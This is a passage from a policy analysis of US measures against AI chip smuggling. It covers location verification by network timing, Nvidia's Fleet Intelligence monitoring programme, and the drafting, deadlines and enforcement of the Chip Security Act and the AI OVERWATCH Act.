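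With so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval around that 100% extends down to 98.5%. At the lower figure, one round of checks on 100,000 chips would misidentify 1,500 of them. Timing is a bigger problem. The test takes about 2.9 seconds, and if that varied by only 1%, the extra 29 milliseconds would be long enough for a signal to travel 2,900 kilometres and back. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an inconsistent running time could hide the fact that a chip had been moved, and that they have yet to establish whether the fingerprints survive transport, power cuts and temperature changes. Alpay and Alpay provide some evidence of stability, since the timing pattern of one chip barely changed over six hours at full load. But they compared chips of different models, which are easier to tell apart than chips of the same model.

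The landmarks must also be trustworthy. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examines public test servers, which network companies run so that customers can measure connections. At 9 of the 18 providers tested, reply times disproved the stated location of at least one server. Alpay and Alpay similarly had to discard one of the 169 devices in the B200 run because it reported a reply too fast to be physically possible from its registered address. These results count against building a landmark network from existing servers without verifying their addresses. They apply less to a purpose-built network, whose operator could inspect the sites. American Security Fund and GeoComply suggest that the landmarks should also regularly time signals to one another, which would reveal any server in the wrong place.

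Specialists also disagree about how hard the system would be to fool. According to the GeoComply paper, a smuggler can make a chip appear farther from a landmark than it is, but never closer. Avellar and Grunewald argue that it can also appear closer, because faster connections can shorten the reply time and an adversary who controlled a landmark could falsify the measurement. To counter these risks, they propose a central register of chips and a denser network of landmarks around high-risk countries. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats network timing measurements as useful supporting evidence, but "not sufficient on their own" for confidence in a location.

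An independent attack on a complete system would help to settle this. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes one. Lucid, a vendor, would build the system and fix its faults, while a government-funded institute would write the test plan without showing it to the company. One aim is for the system to detect when chips are moved without authorisation. Before testing began, the two sides would agree on how to publish the results, including failures. This plan would provide close to the evidence the associations said was missing, and it divides the work better than the joint evaluation they proposed. Outside testers will still need the chipmakers' help because, as Tee and Happel note, knowing a chip's proprietary inner workings would make security testing much easier.

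On trust, then, the associations had a good case in July 2025, and the 2026 studies have given it more detail without removing it.

### From single chips to a fleet

Most of the evidence on scale comes from Nvidia's monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence. *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* (2025), the December announcement, describes it as an optional service that customers install themselves to watch for overheating, wasted power and failing parts. Nvidia did not mention smuggling in the announcement and stressed that its chips contain no hardware tracking technology.

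Eleven months later the company was using the same software against diversion. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, in *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the company said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neocloud" providers (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It now says customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia will also keep checking chips in person at customers' sites.

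This is strong evidence that monitoring software can run on many working machines, but weaker evidence about location. The announcement gives no error rate for the location check, no count of diverted chips found, and no breakdown of the 100,000 by country. Before the new requirement, most of these customers had presumably chosen to install the software, which smugglers would have had no reason to do. The total is also small compared with the tens of millions of chips and servers in the associations' letter, and is less than a quarter of the 450,000 chips that, by one estimate, smugglers moved to China in 2024 and 2025.

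The requirement could produce better evidence because it will reach companies that did not volunteer. If Nvidia gave BIS the results, including how often honest customers fail the check, BIS would have something close to a pilot phase without a statute. But Nvidia can change the terms, and the announcement does not commit Nvidia to publishing anything.

Nvidia had its own reasons to act. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the government was scrutinising the company's export compliance more closely and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress that week. A voluntary programme might also persuade legislators that a mandate is unnecessary. Nvidia's customers have an incentive too, because earlier in November BIS had begun to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand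 and Brazil. An executive at one reseller with Malaysian customers told Martin that his firm would gladly adopt the software if it helped to win approvals.

The programme is in tension with the industry's public position. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), issued on 3 March, the association's president, John Neuffer, opposed "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms. Nvidia, a member, had announced its software three months earlier. The two positions are compatible if the association objects to compulsion or to changes in the chip itself, but its phrase "potentially infeasible" was hard to defend for timed signals. Neuffer offered to explore other approaches with Congress and did not repeat the request for a NIST review.

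Representative Foster recalls that Nvidia's staff privately called the bill's measures feasible, but his account does not settle whether they are. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review, whose interview Newsroom America drew on, asked it to confirm the account. Foster also has an interest in the bill as a cosponsor, and he plans a stricter one that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip.

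Even if he remembers exactly what Nvidia's staff said, its significance depends on which measures they meant. Nvidia can certainly arrange an inspection, which the bill would accept. If the staff meant timed signals, they conceded that the company could build the feature, but they could honestly say so without knowing how often it would raise false alarms in a congested Malaysian data centre or how well it would work against an experienced smuggler.

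### Whether tracking would reduce smuggling

The last of the four claims has a plausible mechanism but, so far, no field result. CSET used simulations to compare the cost of inspections and timed signals across a wide range of assumptions, but a simulation cannot show how smugglers will react to a real system. As an example of such a reaction, Heise online repeats a report that resellers in Asia remove physical trackers from shipments before sending the hardware on.

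A check that continues after installation would help most against schemes that move chips once they have passed inspection. American Security Fund and GeoComply cite a December 2025 report in The Information that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips from data centres in other countries. According to that report, server companies inspected the installations, and the chips were moved to China afterwards. If so, the inspections were accurate at the time but could not detect the later move. A regular timed signal would at least have stopped arriving, and someone could then have investigated.

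Location checks would not affect other routes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the bill, notes that a chip at the same location in Singapore might belong to Google or Microsoft, or to a shell company training models for a Chinese firm. The trade associations made a related point about Chinese users who rent computing power over the internet or travel abroad to use it. These criticisms do not show that location checks are pointless, but a study that measured only distance errors would miss the limits they describe. It would also have to examine how many of the known smuggling cases a location check would have caught, and how early.

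GeoComply's record is good evidence that companies can run location checks on a very large scale under a national security law. Its technology is on more than 200 million devices, and the company points out that the US Treasury already recommends location data to financial companies that must keep out users in sanctioned countries. But this evidence applies less well to AI chips. Phones and laptops can use satellite positioning and other signals that an AI chip in a data centre does not receive. A bank can also block a doubtful customer at once, while BIS has to send someone to find out what has happened to a chip.

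### Study as delay, and the cost of a failed mandate

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund dismissed the proposed review as "a delay tactic". It said the associations had created a "Catch-22" by opposing deployment and then citing the lack of deployment as evidence that the technology would not work. The Action Fund also quoted the White House AI adviser David Sacks as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable.

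The Action Fund's criticism is partly unfair. The associations did not ask for the years of review that it says they did. They complained that nobody had validated the technology worldwide, but they did not make that a requirement. Real-world testing can begin with a few thousand chips. The companies could also have solved this circular problem themselves at any time, as Nvidia has since begun to do.

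Delay is still the right criticism, because the associations' proposal set no deadline for the study. A party that profits from the present arrangement has little reason to finish a study that could end it, and every test leaves some question for another test. The Action Fund did not prove that the associations acted in bad faith, but its criticism doesn't depend on that. Under the proposal, companies that sincerely wanted an answer would have behaved the same way throughout the review as companies that wanted no law at all.

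The effect of waiting a year for the study is harder to calculate than either side suggests, because it depends on how much smuggling location verification would stop, which the study is supposed to measure. The Action Fund estimates that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, a figure within the wide range that other researchers give. No check would have stopped them all. If location verification stopped a quarter, a year without it would let smugglers take 35,000 more chips. If they learned to evade it and it stopped only 1%, the difference would be 1,400 chips.

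Opponents reply that a failed mandate would also do harm, starting with weaker security. American government agencies, hospitals and power companies use the same chips that exporters sell abroad, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that a flaw in the tracking feature could reveal where those chips are or let attackers disable them. Older chips might keep the flaw for years. The center cites the Clipper chip as a precedent, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Officials repeatedly said it was secure. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious design flaw, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

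The Action Fund answers that Clipper let the government read private communications, while timed signals reveal only an approximate position and need only a software update. That difference makes the comparison much weaker, and the fact that a software update is enough also answers the Center's claim that tracking would need extra components. But a software update can also introduce a weakness, and an outside expert found Clipper's by examining a design that its makers had declared safe. Clipper's history therefore supports independent testing more than it supports abandoning location checks.

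Loss of trust would reduce sales. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association with 80 member companies, warned congressional leaders in September 2025 that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as "tracking-free". ITI represents companies that would lose those sales, and it gives no estimate of how many buyers would switch (ITI, 2025). Still, the advertising would be more persuasive if the tracking system produced false accusations or a security scandal in its first year.

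A premature mandate carries a further risk if verification leads to more exports, as supporters expect. In the letter that Senator Cotton's office released in March 2026, the bill's sponsors argued that anti-diversion methods would help American companies "open new markets". The Action Fund expects verification to allow more exports to countries that now seem too risky. If officials approved those exports because they trusted a check that smugglers had learned to defeat, more chips would reach China than under the earlier, more cautious policy. Supporters who expect verification to expand trade therefore have the most to lose from a premature mandate and a strong reason to want the technology tested first.

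### Official steps towards a study

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan two days after the associations' letter. TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) quotes the plan's recommendation that the government "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to keep chips out of countries of concern. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025) lists the Commerce Department, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council as the bodies responsible, working with industry. The recommendation does not name NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department.

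Two legislators who had introduced tracking bills welcomed the sentence as support for location verification, while ITI, in its September letter, asked Congress to back "the AI Action Plan's proposal for a study" in place of the current bill. But "explore leveraging" is an instruction to look for ways to use a technology, not to study whether it works. The recommendation set no test and no date for a result, and TimesLIVE noted that the administration had left open how the technology would work and what it would cost. Congress could not have relied on the recommendation as a substitute for a required assessment, because the agencies could satisfy it with a few meetings.

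On 27 January 2026, NIST held a one-day public workshop on a related subject, with sessions on chip traceability, the ability to follow a chip through the supply chain. NIST listed speakers from the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, and a panel on "opportunities" and "roadblocks" with AMD, Intel, Micron and Qualcomm. Such a workshop can identify the problems that a standard would have to solve, but it does not involve attacking a tracking system or counting its false alarms. No legal duty on exporters depended on its conclusions.

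The bill's sponsors later adopted part of the associations' idea and added the deadline that the associations had left out. Huizenga's June 2026 draft amendment, which the House Rules Committee has published, would require the Secretary of Commerce to consult outside experts and report to Congress within 210 days of enactment.

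## The Chip Security Act in 2026: an assessment placed before the rule

Representative Huizenga's draft amendment of 28 June 2026 puts a study ahead of the Chip Security Act's main mandate. It gives the Secretary of Commerce 210 days to recommend ways of catching diverted chips and a year to require them. The requirement applies only to the extent that it is consistent with the recommendations. In the 2025 texts, only the later, additional requirements depended on a study. The amendment ties the main mandate to the study only weakly, because the rule does not have to wait for the report and the wording supports opposite conclusions about what happens if the report never appears.

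### The committee's text of March 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 42 to 0 for an earlier version of the bill on 26 March. Huizenga said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and from industry feedback. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, quotes the bill's main clauses.

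The committee kept the one-year deadline of the July 2025 draft but changed what companies have to check. The 2025 texts required location verification, while the committee's text requires a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". The 28 June text defines that term as any country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country the Secretary names.

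This test is easier to pass. A company with chips in Kuala Lumpur would only need to show that the chips are not in China or another listed country, and a quick reply to a landmark server in Malaysia would prove it. But if a licensed Malaysian firm passed its chips to an unlicensed shell company across town, the chips would still be in Malaysia, and a mechanism that missed the transfer would comply with the law.

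Supporters continued to describe the bill as a location mandate. The summary that FDD Action (2026) circulated the day before the vote lists location verification mechanisms, installed before export, as the bill's first requirement. Under the committee's definition, however, periodic audits would be enough.

The mandate applies "to the maximum extent practicable", which lets the Secretary take cost and difficulty into account. If the Secretary thought timed signals were impracticable in Indonesia, the rule could omit them for that country, and the clause does not require a published finding or an explanation. But the word "maximum" narrows this discretion, since a Secretary who accepts that a check is practicable has no obvious right to require less.

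It is also unclear what the phrase qualifies. It may limit the duty, so that the Secretary must require mechanisms only where that is practicable. Or it may describe the verification, so that every exported chip needs a mechanism, but the mechanism need only be as reliable as circumstances allow. Neither reading makes the mandate depend on a study. The techniques must still be "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, as in 2025.

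The committee's text also changed the duty to report problems. The May 2025 text would have required a company to report credible information that a chip had gone astray. The March text requires the final rule to make companies tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not reached a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A failed check would therefore have to be reported even without any sign of smuggling. If 1% of 100,000 chips kept failing for innocent reasons, BIS would receive reports on 1,000 of them. Those reports would burden a small agency, but they would also provide evidence about false alarms of a kind that nobody had yet published.

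### The June timetable

Huizenga then tried to attach the measure to the annual defence bill. Members had until 18 June to submit amendments, according to the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026). His 17 June version, like the committee's text, requires verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The 28 June version, on the Rules Committee's website, replaces that phrase and sets the following timetable.

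| Step | Deadline after enactment | Latest date if the president signs on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce starts the assessment | Same day | 1 January 2027 |
| Report to Congress | 210 days | 30 July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | 28 September 2027 |
| Final rule | One year | 1 January 2028 |
| First assessment of enhancements | Two years | 1 January 2029 |
| Last assessment of enhancements | Five years | 1 January 2032 |

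Every deadline runs from enactment, so a late report would leave officials less time to write the rule without giving companies more time. A report 60 days late would arrive on the day the proposed rule was due, and one 155 days late would arrive on the day the final rule was due. Even if everything went to plan, officials would have only 95 days after the proposal to collect and read comments and finish the rule.

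The assessment must identify mechanisms, analyse their costs and recommend a set that would "effectively detect diversion and smuggling". The set must also be technically feasible and cost-effective and preserve US technology leadership. The department has to consult the public, chip companies, outside specialists and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The industry has no joint role in the evaluation, unlike in the review that the trade associations proposed in July 2025. Effectiveness is a better test than "feasible and appropriate", because a signal that works in a laboratory may still fail to detect smuggling.

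However, the department does not have to test anything. It could complete the assessment from documents and meetings, without measuring how often an honest data centre fails a check or paying anyone to try to fool a check. The assessment due after two years asks more searching questions about possible enhancements, covering their reliability, any new security weaknesses and the cost of defeating them at scale. By then the basic mechanisms would have been compulsory for a year.

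The later assessments would still produce some evidence about the basic mandate. Officials would have to consider how to improve the mechanisms already in use, including their ability to detect diversion, and respond to industry's experience with them. If they identified an enhancement, the Secretary would have to develop incentives for companies to adopt it and could also make it compulsory. This clarifies the August 2025 draft, in which the same finding led to both an incentive and an order. But the Secretary would not have to withdraw a mechanism even if an assessment found that it was not working.

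The mandate in the 28 June text is also more flexible. The Secretary may require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies, and does not have to require hardware changes. The requirements don't apply to chips in the United States or to firms that only manufacture chips for others. Attestations may come from American companies, their subsidiaries, or any other entity that the Secretary considers reliable. The conditions on continuous control of the chips mention only the American companies, so a foreign operator that the Secretary trusted might face a looser test than an American company such as Microsoft.

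### From "practicable" to "consistent with the recommendations"

A few words of the mandate clause changed between 17 and 28 June. The Secretary must now require chip security mechanisms "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in the report to Congress. The earlier wording let the Secretary decide what was practicable while writing the rule and keep the reasons private. The limits of the mandate now come from the report, which Congress will have read and which must be unclassified apart from an optional annex.

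The new wording makes the decision easier to examine. A Secretary whose report recommended only audits could not rely on this clause to impose timed signals five months later. But the wording also removes the pressure to do as much as possible. A Secretary who wanted a modest rule could write modest recommendations and then follow them, because the same official controls both the report and the rule, and no outside body has to agree with either.

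The drafting leaves some doubt about which recommendations the mandate covers. The mandate clause refers to those submitted under "section (a)(3)", presumably meaning subsection (a)(3), which lists the contents of the report. The only recommendations the list names concern relaxing export controls for chips that have the mechanisms. The recommended set of mechanisms appears two paragraphs earlier, as part of the assessment. Since the report has to present the results of the assessment, it should include that set, and this is surely what the drafters meant. A lawyer could still use the wording to contest the rule.

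The clause also keeps the old test of what is feasible on the date of enactment, which fits badly with a study that begins that day. Read literally, the clause would bar the Secretary from requiring a method that became feasible during the study, even one the report recommended, until that method could be added as an enhancement.

Some duties had become optional by 28 June. The final rule "may include" the duty to report failed checks, where the committee's text had said "includes". The drafters apparently did not adjust the rest of the amendment, which still directs the Secretary to invite comments on procedures for "such notifications" although no earlier clause mentions any. Enhancements, which were compulsory in May 2025, had already become optional in March. The Secretary must consult the public both during the study and on the rule. A fuller consultation with companies, security specialists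 and researchers is compulsory during the study, but the Secretary only "should" hold one when writing the rule.

The loss of compulsory reporting matters most for the quality of the evidence. If the Secretary left it out, an exporter could find that a tenth of its checks failed and not tell BIS. To get the figures, BIS would have to use its separate power to demand information, and it would need to know what to ask for. The later assessments would depend largely on what companies chose to disclose.

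### Three outcomes for the study

Suppose first that the department reports on 30 July 2027 and is satisfied. It recommends attestations for large American cloud companies, timed signals for smaller operators in South-East Asia and audits for data centres with no outside connection. The proposed rule follows in September and the final rule by 1 January 2028. Exporters may have to comply that day, because the Act sets no separate date for them. But they will have known the likely content for five months, which is close to the six months that companies would need to deploy location verification by the most optimistic estimate.

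Whether this prevents a premature mandate depends on how the department spent its 210 days. It could have asked Nvidia for records from the monitoring software that already covers more than 100,000 chips and hired specialists to attack the location check, or it could have cited a demonstration on a single H100 and a few meetings with vendors. Either way, a favourable report delivered on time would lead to the same obligation.

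The effect of the wording is hardest to predict if the Secretary finds no mechanism feasible. If the Secretary recommends none, the natural reading is that no requirement is consistent with the recommendations, so exporters would not have to do anything. But the assessment clause requires the Secretary to recommend a set of mechanisms, without the words "if any" that the drafters used for enhancements, so a report without a set would arguably be incomplete. The deadlines for the proposed and final rules also have no exceptions, so the Secretary might have to publish a rule that required nothing.

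This outcome is unlikely on technical grounds, because on-site audits count as a mechanism and are clearly feasible. A Secretary could reach it more easily on economic grounds, by finding that no set of mechanisms was cost-effective or that all of them endangered American technology leadership. A provision meant to guard against unready technology could therefore block a mandate even if the technology worked.

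The amendment does not require anyone to revisit the question after such a finding. The assessments that begin in year two concern improvements to mechanisms the Secretary has already required, and there would be no such mechanisms. The Secretary could still act under other export control powers.

A mixed result is more plausible than either extreme. The department might recommend audits and attestations but conclude that timed signals were not ready for general use. The rule would then omit them, and the Secretary could add them as an enhancement once the evidence had improved. The 28 June wording works best in this case, because a partly negative finding would remove the unready technology and leave the rest of the mandate in place. Under "maximum extent practicable", a Secretary could have reached the same result without first having to set out a position for Congress.

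If the department produces no report, the mandate clause refers to recommendations that do not exist. On one reading, the Secretary has no recommendations to contradict and must impose the full requirement by the end of the year. On the other, the requirement extends only as far as the recommendations do, so there is no requirement. The separate deadlines for the rule favour the first reading, since they apply whether or not anyone has written a report. The second reading better fits the clause's apparent purpose of basing the rule on the study.

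In practice the result would depend on the Secretary. A Secretary who had ignored the first deadline might ignore the others too, leaving exporters with no new duty, because the amendment places the obligation to act on the Secretary. But an impatient Secretary could skip the report, adopt the first reading and issue a rule, since nothing in the amendment expressly forbids a rule from taking effect before the report. The 28 June text is therefore only partly a study-first provision, because although a completed study limits the mandate, the mandate may still take effect without one.

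### The competitiveness waiver

The Secretary may waive any requirement in the amendment, but only after determining that chip security mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that other export control powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips that escape the requirements. The August 2025 draft required the Secretary to issue one particular kind of export rule before using the waiver. The new version refers to "any and all authorities" under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export control statute. Taken literally, this could require the Secretary to try every power in the Act, though a Secretary would probably claim that trying the relevant ones was enough.

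Congress must receive a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before the waiver takes effect, up from seven days in August 2025. To suspend the requirement before a final rule on 1 January 2028, the Secretary would have to notify Congress by 2 December 2027. A waiver might not be possible that early, because the first determination concerns the effects of implementing the mechanisms, which companies would not yet have been required to adopt.

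As in August 2025, the waiver would be little help if the technology didn't work, because the Secretary would still need evidence that foreign chips were replacing American ones. That evidence may be hard to find. FDD Action quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy, as saying that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. If McGuire is right, few buyers with a choice would switch to avoid an audit.

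A waiver has no end date, so one granted for a temporary problem could last indefinitely. The Secretary would also have to assess foreign chips every year with no end date, but the assessments of chip security mechanisms would stop after the fifth year, leaving Congress without a regular study of whether the checks caught smugglers.

### Who could enforce the deadlines

Courts would probably offer little help to a campaign group that wanted the rule on time or an exporter that wanted the report first. Both would normally rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make rules and how people can challenge them in court. One of its provisions allows a judge to order an agency to take action that it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. But the amendment applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act to the new requirements, and that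 section exempts the department's export control work from most of the 1946 law, including this provision.

Other routes are narrow. A court can issue a writ of mandamus, an order requiring an official to perform a clear legal duty, but judges rarely grant one, and the person asking must show a concrete injury. A lawsuit over a late report to Congress would be especially weak, because the report was owed to Congress. An exporter could perhaps defy a rule that the department had issued without a report and, if the department sought a penalty, argue that the rule was invalid. But the exporter would be risking that penalty, and the ambiguity in the mandate clause would give the department a reasonable counterargument.

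The exemption also covers the usual requirement to publish a proposed rule and take comments. The amendment restores a version of this by requiring a proposal by day 270, which gives companies more warning than export control law normally guarantees. But suing the Secretary for skipping the proposal would be as hard as suing over a skipped report. The amendment also applies section 1761(h) of the same Act, which protects confidential information that companies give the department, so some of the best evidence about false alarms could remain unpublished.

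Enforcement would fall mainly to Congress. The report would go to the Senate Banking Committee and to two House committees, Foreign Affairs and Energy and Commerce. Their members could call the Secretary to a hearing, hold up nominations in the Senate or press for conditions on the department's budget. These methods work when legislators stay interested, but they are slow compared with a 210-day deadline and could not give an exporter a remedy against a premature rule.

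### Too slow, or too quick to test anything

Rehman objects that the timetable is far too long. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, even basic mechanisms might not be required until December 2027. Enhanced mechanisms could take about four years, two for the assessment and two more for the requirement. They might never be required at all, because the Secretary only "may" impose them. Rehman expects AI to advance so quickly that some of these deadlines could come too late to matter.

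The present deadline is 185 days later than the May 2025 one. Based on the Action Fund's estimate of smuggling, that delay would allow nearly 18,000 extra chips through if the checks could have stopped a quarter of the trade, and about 700 if they could have stopped 1%. Because of the widening gap that McGuire describes, each of those chips would be more valuable to a Chinese buyer than one smuggled in 2025.

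Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the timetable. Huizenga's remark about industry feedback is consistent with that but does not prove it. The extension first appears in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July. The association and six other groups sent their joint letter six days later, although they may well have lobbied privately before then.

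The best reply to the complaint, which Rehman also makes, is that the periods are upper limits. The Secretary could report after 60 days, propose a rule the following week and finish it by the summer. The Commerce Department could also use its existing powers without waiting for the bill, as the sponsors urged in March. Rehman therefore wants the public to press the department to finish before its deadlines.

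But the lack of minimum periods in the timetable is also a weakness in the study. Nothing in the amendment would prevent the Secretary from rushing through the assessment in a month to satisfy critics who wanted speed. Even 210 days is tight for a serious test. Officials would have to choose the methods, sign agreements with companies, install the software in several countries, collect results and write them up, in an agency that is short of staff and money. They might just have time for a trial of three or four months on a few thousand chips, but not for a year of observation, which would be long enough to see how smugglers adapted.

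Neither June text has a pilot phase, although the drafters of the defence bill were familiar with the idea. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a guide to the floor debate, lists amendments for pilot programmes on glucose monitors for service members and on moving military freight between road and rail. The House adopted both by voice vote, along with an amendment ending any pilot programme in the bill within two years unless its own clause set an earlier date. A trial of chip tracking would have fitted this pattern easily.

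The Secretary could create something similar by using the power to vary requirements. The rule might require timed signals only in Malaysia and accept audits everywhere else, and the department could compare the results after a year. That would be a sensible use of the clause, but the Secretary would decide whether to do it, and companies in the trial region would already be legally required to take part.

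The June texts also have no sunset clause. The power to require each enhancement appears to lapse two years after the assessment that identified it, but the basic mandate would continue until Congress repealed it or the Secretary waived it.

Rehman also objects to the definition's call for "periodic" audits. An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand, so Rehman wants random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. The objection is sound, given the reports of chips leaving for China after inspectors had gone. But the statute needn't change, because the Secretary could specify surprise visits in the rule. The 210-day report would be a natural place to assess how much difference surprise visits make.

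### The defence bill in December 2026

The House seems to have passed its defence bill without any version of the Act. The Cloakroom's guide lists no chip security amendment, though it skips number 43 and so may be incomplete. Huizenga's only entry concerns the transfer of missile technology to Australia and the United Kingdom. The Office of the Speaker's *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) announced the bill's passage on 22 July. The vote was mainly along party lines, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

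Senators took a different route and by 13 July were filing amendments to S. 4784, the Senate's bill to authorise defence spending for fiscal year 2027 (Congressional Record, 2026). Two days later the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) relayed a report that the manager's amendment, a package of changes assembled by the senators in charge of the bill on the floor, would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures. The report relied on unnamed sources and added that much about the Senate bill was still in flux. American Compass, a conservative think tank, published a letter asking Congress to keep all three measures in the final law, but the letter also described them as only "reportedly" in the package. Beijing nonetheless denounced the prospect of their inclusion, as Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported on 17 July.

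These reports name the Act but do not specify its text, which leaves open the questions that matter most to exporters. The Senate bill, S. 1705, began with a 180-day mandate and no study of location verification. The House committee's version allows a year and requires whatever is practicable. Huizenga's 28 June version adds the report and ties the mandate to it. Negotiators could choose any of these or write something new.

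By October the full Senate had still not passed its defence bill, and the two chambers' leaders were left to settle a joint text. Senator Scott's support on 3 December removed the last known obstacle to including the chip measures, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal wrote on 4 December that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add them and, citing Bloomberg, that the package could appear within days. Congress had not published the final text by then, so it was still unknown whether the Secretary would have to study the technology before requiring it.

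## Time limits on chip export controls: the AI OVERWATCH Act and the expired Export Administration Act

A sunset clause should make legislators review a law before it can continue. The Chip Security Act has none, but the AI OVERWATCH Act, another chip measure headed for the same defence bill, would reportedly ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for at least 18 months. The drafts that Congress published in the spring and summer of 2026 give no end date for the ban. They bar the Commerce Department from changing the definition of a banned chip for a set period, after which the ban continues until the department acts.

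The Export Administration Act of 1979 had an expiry date. It lapsed six times, and successive presidents kept its controls in force during those lapses, for about 27 years in total, by declaring emergencies.

### What would end the ban

The bill responds to a change of policy. Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) reports that the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. In January BIS dropped its presumption against such licences and began to review them case by case. On 21 January the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill by its chairman, Representative Brian Mast. Senator Jim Banks introduced the Senate version, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 30 April with five cosponsors from both parties. Mast's amendment to the defence bill, which the House Rules Committee published in a draft of 27 June,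 sets the same terms for the ban.

Both texts divide advanced data-centre chips into two tiers. A "covered" chip needs an export licence, and Commerce must notify Congress before granting one. Commerce must refuse every application for a "restricted" chip. The rules apply to any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China or another country of concern, so they also apply to a Chinese firm's data centre in Malaysia.

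Whether a chip is restricted depends on a score called total processing performance, which combines how many operations the chip performs per second with the length of the numbers it works on. A chip that scores 21,000 or more is restricted. The H200 scores about 15,800, and Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000. For chips first sold after 1 January 2026, the threshold is 4,800. A chip launched in 2027 with a third of the H200's score would therefore be banned, while the H200 itself could still get a licence. Khawam explains that Nvidia had designed an earlier chip, the H20, to fall just below the limits then in force, and the drafters wanted to prevent a repeat.

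The clause that imposes the ban has no end date, but the texts bar the head of BIS from changing the thresholds until 24 months after the Commerce Secretary sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China. If BIS then raised the threshold from 21,000 to 40,000, the B200 would drop into the lower tier and Nvidia could apply for licences to sell it. This is presumably what people meant when they described the committee's bill as a two-year ban, although two years is only the earliest point at which the ban could loosen. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) gave the length as "at least two years", as did Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, in Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

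The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so Commerce decides when to start the two-year wait before BIS can change the thresholds. An administration that wanted to sell H200s would have a strong reason to submit the strategy soon, because the bill cancels existing licences for covered chips and orders the department to refuse new ones until 14 days after the strategy reaches Congress. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027 and Commerce submitted the strategy on 1 March, the department could consider H200 applications again from 15 March, and BIS could first change the thresholds on 1 March 2029.

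Even then, a change must meet several conditions. It must have no adverse impact on national security, though the text does not say who decides this. At least 30 days before the change takes effect, the Commerce Secretary must consult two congressional committees and send them an updated strategy, prepared with other departments and in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence. The Operating Committee for Export Policy, an interagency body that Commerce chairs, must also approve the change by majority vote, but Congress does not vote on it.

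The strategy would contain some useful evidence. It must assess how chip exports would affect China's military and surveillance capabilities, compare Chinese chip production with that of the United States and its allies, and estimate what China could do with only its own chips. It must also determine whether China would slow its domestic chip programme if its companies could buy American chips. This question is central to the dispute over the ban, because David Sacks argued as White House AI adviser that sales would keep Chinese developers on American hardware and weaken their incentive to build their own.

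But officials would have to answer it at the start, before seeing how China responded to the ban. The production figures must cover fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027, so a strategy submitted in March would have to rely partly on forecasts. The 24-month update could correct those forecasts, but the text does not specify what an update must contain, and Commerce needs to write one only if it wants to change a threshold. If officials do nothing, the ban stays in force and nobody has to report on whether it is working.

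This makes the clause close to the opposite of a sunset clause, because the ban stays in place unless officials act and produce a document first. It resembles a study-first provision for loosening a restriction. Its supporters would probably be happy with that description, since they think mistaken exports are the greater danger and can't be undone.

### From 24 months to 18

In July 2026 the senators managing the defence bill cut the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months, according to a news item that the Office of Senator Banks reposted. In *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a press release from the day before, Senator Jim Banks, the sponsor, wrote that the measure affirms the president's existing ban and "extends it for 18 months". In December Faisal reported the period as "at least 18 months".

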